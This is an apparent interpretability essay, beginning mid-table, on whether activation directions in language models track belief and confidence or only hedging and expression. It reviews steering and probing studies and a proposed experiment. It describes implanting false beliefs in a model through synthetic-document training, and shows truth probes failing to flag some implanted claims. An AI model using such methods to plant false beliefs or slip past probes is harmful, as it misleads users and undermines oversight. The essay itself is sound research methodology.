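| 2. New topics in the same sentence form | It doesn't depend on one topic, but may track association or likelihood | It is specific to the topic |
| 3. Negations and reversed comparisons | Association is an unlikely explanation | A reversal suggests association; a score near 0.5 may mean that rival properties cancel out |
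| 4. A task left out of training, with right and wrong answers to the same question | It tracks something that the tasks share, which could be self-judgement | It is specific to certain tasks, unless a new probe fails too |
| 5. Instructions that call for a wrong answer | It doesn't merely track compliance | A reversal suggests compliance or readiness to give the requested answer |
| 6. True and false answers after the same persona prompt, matched for style | It is consistent with default belief | It may follow the character, or the prompt may have changed the belief |
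| 7. Characters whose beliefs and speech differ | A low score for "The Earth is flat" in all four cases fits default belief | The pattern shows whether it follows the character's belief or speech |

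## Intervening on activations and on beliefs

A direction can pass all seven tests and still play no part in how the model produces its answers. To test whether it meets the criterion of use, a researcher has to change the activations and see what else changes. But steering a model along a direction can make it hedge whether the direction represents doubt or only hedging words, so successful steering doesn't show which of the two she has found.

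### Why the outcome matters more than the size of the effect

Suppose that epistemic state varies along **u** and expression along **v**, both of length one and at right angles. Suppose also that an outcome *Y*, such as the number of hedges, depends on the state with strength α and on expression with strength β. A push of *m* along a direction **d** of length one then changes the outcome by about

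$$\Delta Y = m\,\big[\alpha\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}) + \beta\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v})\big]$$

If β is larger than α, choosing the direction or layer with the largest effect on hedging favours expression over the internal epistemic state, much as counting abstentions can favour readiness to decline over knowledge. Showing that the chosen direction has a larger effect than random directions doesn't rule this out. The researcher needs an outcome that a change in wording alone would not affect, so that β is about zero.

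### How Gemma 3 arrives at a confidence rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for a rating or has already done so by the end of its answer. They had Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, answer trivia questions. In a second prompt, they showed it each question with its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

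They compared two positions. One is the newline straight after the answer, where the activation can't contain anything from the request for a rating, because that comes later in the prompt. The other is the prompt's final colon, from which the model writes the label. They intervened at both in four ways:

| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering*: add a direction from low to high stated confidence, or subtract it | Most effective in layers 21 to 25 | Most effective in layers 30 to 35 |
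| *Patching*: overwrite the answer, then restore one original activation | Partial recovery of the rating, highest at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 |
| *Mean ablation*: replace the activation with an average over many questions | Partial disruption, greatest at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
| *Swap*: replace the activation with one from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same pattern in later layers |

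None of the four had a clear effect at the token just after the newline. In the patching experiment, overwriting the answer's tokens with averages lowered the rating to the lowest label. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model computes the label directly from that activation.

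The researchers also blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the rating. It also takes other routes, because in the original prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could attend to the answer, and 40% still changed when only the newline could.

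Together these results are strong evidence that a signal influencing the rating exists before the model reads the request for one. The signal may arise somewhat less automatically than Kumaran and colleagues suggest, because the prompt opens by introducing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which could be enough to start an evaluation. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, ablating the newline had no effect, probably because the written reasoning carries the same information.

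### What the swaps and the hedge check rule out

The swaps test whether the newline's activation contains only the answer, which the model could then evaluate later. Each question's activation was replaced twice, once with that of a question with similar stated confidence and once with that of a question with very different confidence, both matched for length. The first swap measures how much any foreign activation disrupts the rating. The second moved the rating towards the other question's rating by more than this disruption, whether that meant raising or lowering it. So the activation carries something that correlates with the rating and still affects it when moved to an unrelated question.

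The control doesn't identify what that something is. Answers rated "Almost certain" differ from answers rated "No chance" in everything that affects ratings, including answer evidence, familiarity and readiness to stand by the answer, so a swap between questions with different ratings changes all of these together, while a swap between questions with similar ratings leaves them roughly equal. A more informative version would swap activations that have the same stated confidence but different answer evidence, and then activations that have the same evidence but different stated confidence.

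The steering direction has a similar limitation. It is the average activation for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average for 25 rated "No chance", and all 50 answers were correct. In Lu's terms, it compares correct answers the model accepts with correct answers it rejects, so it is by construction a direction for self-judgement or stated confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues say they ruled out linguistic hedging by having GPT-4o-mini check that none of the answers, mostly a few tokens long, contained words like "maybe" or "perhaps". This check excludes a direction that reflects hedges already in the text, but not one that reflects hedges the model is disposed to write next, and the newline after an answer is where a model might add "but I'm not certain". The two labels that define the direction are also expressions of doubt and certainty. A better check would be to instruct the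 model to respond cautiously or boldly and see whether the activation at the newline changes. The researchers leave this to future work.

They also argue that their interventions stay within the natural range of activations. But by their own figures, the stronger of their two main pushes, about 15% of an activation's usual length, goes outside that range. The steered activation had a cosine of 0.992 to 0.994 with the original, while natural activations at that position nearly always had a cosine of at least 0.998 with each other. A more reassuring result is that an equally strong push at the neighbouring token moved the activation there about as far and had no effect on the rating.

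At the newline, activations explained 38% of the variance in ratings beyond the 10% that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained. The researchers take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. They may be right, but the ratings were no better at identifying correct answers (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (0.75). In Kumaran's separate study of commitment, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain predicted abstention but not correctness. The same could be true of the extra variance here.

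All of these experiments use the model's confidence rating as the outcome. They show where the expressed confidence comes from and that its source is present before the model is asked for a rating. This is an advance, but any activation direction that controls ratings would produce the same effects.

### When the outcome is abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses a decision as its outcome. The experiment has four phases, mostly on the same 1,000 factual questions:

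1. The model picks one of four options. The researchers record the calibrated probability of its choice and, from a separate prompt, its stated confidence.
2. The model sees the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers repeat this with 500 of the questions while steering Gemma 3 27B.
4. They tell the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0% to 100%.

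In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. When its calibrated probability from the first phase was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. This effect was about ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily it could be answered from Wikipedia. The probability alone was still only a modest predictor of abstention, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no improvement over predicting the average rate.

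Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from confidence moving between the abstain option and the real options, and 26% from a change in the policy that turns confidence into a decision.

This division is hard to accept, because the measure of confidence includes the decision. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the model's calibrated probabilities for the real options and $p_5$ its probability for abstaining. The researchers use the margin

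$$M = \max(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4) - p_5$$

Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when *M* is negative. The steering direction contrasts answers with high and low *M*, and the supposed shift in confidence is the change in *M*. Steering that changed only how readily Gemma abstains would therefore count as a shift in confidence.

For example, suppose the real options have probabilities of 0.37, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10, and abstaining has 0.25. A push triples the weight of abstaining and leaves the others alone. After rescaling to a total of 1, abstaining has 0.50 and the best real option has about 0.25, so *M* falls from 0.12 to −0.25. But the first option is still as likely relative to the other three as it was before. The researchers could avoid this problem by dividing each real option's probability by the total for all four, as they do elsewhere in the paper, and testing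 whether the push still changes the result.

The accuracy of the remaining answers also shows that the direction controls how often Gemma abstains far better than it identifies the questions Gemma would get wrong. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, compared with 55.1% when it had to answer all of them.

Probes on Gemma's activations just before its first-phase answer explained 58% of the variance in calibrated probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The best probe for whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the calibrated probability's 0.62. Any information about correctness that this probe captured beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (0.51). These activations therefore contain a lot of information about how confident the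 model will be but little about whether it will be right. The confidence signal could still be the model's genuine estimate of whether it is right, though a poor one.

### Is abstention partly a policy about expression?

In the second phase, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated probability was about 77%, while Gemma reached that point at about 38%. GPT-4o also followed explicit thresholds loosely. When it was instructed to answer whenever it was more than 46% sure, it still abstained half the time at a calibrated probability of 80%.

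Gemma barely responded to the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, abstaining on under 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o's responses also depended on wording in Kumaran's study of commitment.

The activations before the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers removed what both confidence measures could explain. At that point, the prompt had not yet offered any way to abstain. The researchers don't know what this signal is, but it might be doubt that neither measure captures or a general reluctance to commit to an answer.

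Abstention is still a better outcome to measure than a rating, because the model gives something up when it abstains. But β isn't zero, since steering along a direction for declining would change abstention without changing any belief. This also limits what we can conclude from Kumaran's experiment, which steered Gemma 4's activations along a stated-confidence direction and changed how often it abstained.

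### Steering self-correction

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a wider range of outcomes. They looked in Qwen3-8B for a direction that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed, and built it without using words that express confidence. In 300 artificial conversations, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The direction is calculated from the paragraphs written after the player has discovered the rule. It is the average activation after the point where the new paragraph satisfies the rule, minus the average before that point.

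Steering upwards made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a partial solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct, and less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it would turn out *incorrect*. This is a good control, since a direction that merely promoted "yes" would have made that answer more likely for both questions. Steering upwards also made the model backtrack less often and write shorter code with fewer comments, and steering downwards did the opposite.

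These outcomes depend more on expression than they appear to. Jiang and colleagues counted backtracking by searching for phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", but steering the model along a direction for sounding doubtful would also produce those phrases. The number of comments in a program is largely a matter of style. Counting how often the model switches to another method would be more convincing.

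Another of their experiments suggests that the direction doesn't track only success at the task. They trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the copies' activations then tended to score higher on that word. When they asked these copies to use the word in the names of functions and variables, the code had fewer comments, as it did under upward steering. Since these names don't affect whether a program works, the direction may partly track something like expected approval, which usually coincides with success.

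### Changing the belief instead of the activation

A researcher can also work in the other direction, by changing what the model believes and checking whether the score follows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The claims ranged from plausible news after the end of the model's training data to an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three methods:

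- *Prompting*: a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible, the best of 20.
- *Editing*: direct changes to the weights that link a subject to a fact.
- *Training on synthetic documents*: 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world where the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They looked for three signs of belief. The first is *generality*, which means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and documents both succeeded for most claims, while editing mostly failed.

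The second is *robustness*. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to criticise a text that asserted the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had been given in a prompt, but it mostly kept claims it had learned from documents unless they contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers also tried telling the model to pretend that the claim was true. It then did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. This condition is the closest to assertion without belief, and the robustness tests detected it.

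Neither sign is conclusive. The documents describe consequences of each claim, so the model may be recalling some of what looks like inference. A model that accepts a claim because of a prompt may also be right to drop it when a later instruction calls it false, so dropping the claim could mean that the belief was real but based on weak evidence. Some cases are also mixed. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about gravity.

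### What the probes found

The third sign is *internal representation*. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge, then applied them to each implanted claim and the fact it replaced. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Both prompting and documents succeeded for most claims, apart from the most absurd.

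The probes therefore gave similar readings for claims the model would soon abandon and claims it would defend. This counts against treating a truth probe as a measure of settled belief. The probes may instead track what the model is prepared to assert in the current context. But the researchers wrote the prompts to persuade, so the prompts, like a persona, might have changed the belief itself, in which case the probes were right. Instructing the model to pretend is a cleaner test because it gives the model no reason to believe the claim.

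The researchers then used a stricter probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the false claims from documents as false, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about conceivable earlier events.

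Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe could tell these claims from genuine knowledge. Their test supports only the weaker conclusion that no direction learned from the other 59 subjects transferred to these claims. Even when a probe does detect an implanted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. When they decomposed the probe, they found that it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text was, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages did. Including true implanted facts controls for synthetic text in general, but not for surprise that appears mainly in documents about false claims.

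### Crossing belief with assertion

These methods suggest a test that varies belief and assertion independently. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment.

The researcher trains one copy of a model on documents that say cakes bake at 450°F, and another on the same number of documents in the same style that say 350°F. She then gives both copies the sentence "Cakes bake at 450°F", an instruction about which temperature to give, and a warning that the instruction is not evidence. The model replies with a letter whose meaning the prompt assigns, as in Jayabahu's game, so that the required reply is "A" in all four combinations of copy and instruction. She should also repeat the test with other letters.

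| Documents say | Instruction | Score for the 450°F claim along a belief direction | Score along an expression direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F | Give 450°F | High | High |
| 450°F | Give 350°F | High | Low |
| 350°F | Give 450°F | Low | High |
| 350°F | Give 350°F | Low | Low |

The researcher should fit the direction on unrelated facts before training and then keep it fixed. Training can change activations in ways unrelated to belief, so she should check that the direction still separates other known facts in both copies of the model. It also helps to use many claims, with one copy learning the false version of half of them and the true version of the rest, and the other copy learning the reverse. A general difference between the copies then can't be mistaken for a difference in belief.

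Before looking at the scores, she needs to test each copy for generality and robustness, without any instruction, to confirm that it has acquired the intended belief. Otherwise a low score could mean that the training failed. She also needs to check that the model followed the instruction in each case.

Let $s_{11}$ to $s_{00}$ be the average scores, where the first digit is 1 if the documents say 450°F and the second is 1 if the instruction does. The effects of belief and assertion are

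$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11}-s_{01}) + (s_{10}-s_{00})\big]$$

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11}-s_{10}) + (s_{01}-s_{00})\big]$$

If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in the order of the table, *B* is 0.6 and *E* is 0.1, so the direction mostly follows belief. It should also score the second row above the third, since in both rows the model believes one thing and asserts the other.

### Outcomes to record

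A high *B* shows that the score responds to belief, but not that the model uses the direction. To test whether it does, the researcher pushes the activations towards "false" in the copy that believes 450°F, while still requiring the same reply. She then records what the model does in separate tasks. Pushing along a belief direction should change the model's bets, inferences and searches for information, whereas an expression direction should have little effect on these but change what the model says when it can choose its own words.

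**Bets.** The model tries to maximise its points in a game and can accept or reject a bet that gains *g* points if the claim is true and loses *ℓ* if it is false. The threshold is the same as for committing to an answer, ℓ/(*g* + ℓ), so varying *ℓ* shows roughly what probability the model gives the claim. A language model may not care about points, as Herrmann and Levinstein would object, but it only has to play the game competently. Offering bets on the opposite claim as well separates doubt from caution:

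| | Implied probability of 450°F | Implied probability that it is not 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After a push that weakens the belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After a push that only makes the model cautious | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A weaker belief makes one bet less attractive and the other more so. Caution makes the model reject more bets of both kinds.

To test inferences, the researcher asks the model to estimate a quantity that depends on the claim, such as how long a bakery's oven needs to heat up, without mentioning the baking temperature. The training documents should leave out these consequences so that the model can't recall them. If the push works by changing the model's belief, the estimate should move towards the 350°F copy's estimate. A push that only makes the model sound less sure might add "roughly", but shouldn't move the number in that direction.

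A researcher can test whether an intervention on activations changed a model's belief by letting the model look up facts before a task and deducting points for each search. If the intervention created doubt about a cake's baking temperature, the model should look that up more often. The researcher should also count searches for unrelated facts, because an intervention that makes the model check everything has changed its habits more than its belief about cakes.

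Each of these outcomes involves a different policy, such as an attitude to risk or a habit of checking, so a direction for expression is unlikely to shift all three in the way a change of belief would. Random directions of the same length and a separately fitted hedging direction should serve as controls.

To test an uncertainty direction, the researcher would vary doubt instead of a false belief. She would train one copy of the model on documents that all give the same date for an invented event, and another on documents that disagree about the date. She would then ask each copy for the date, once with an instruction to hedge and once with an instruction to answer plainly. Scores along an uncertainty direction should be higher for the copy trained on conflicting documents under both instructions, while scores along a hedging direction should be higher when the instruction is to hedge. Conflicting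 documents might instead make the model confident in one date, so she would first have to check that they had created doubt, using repeated answers and bets.
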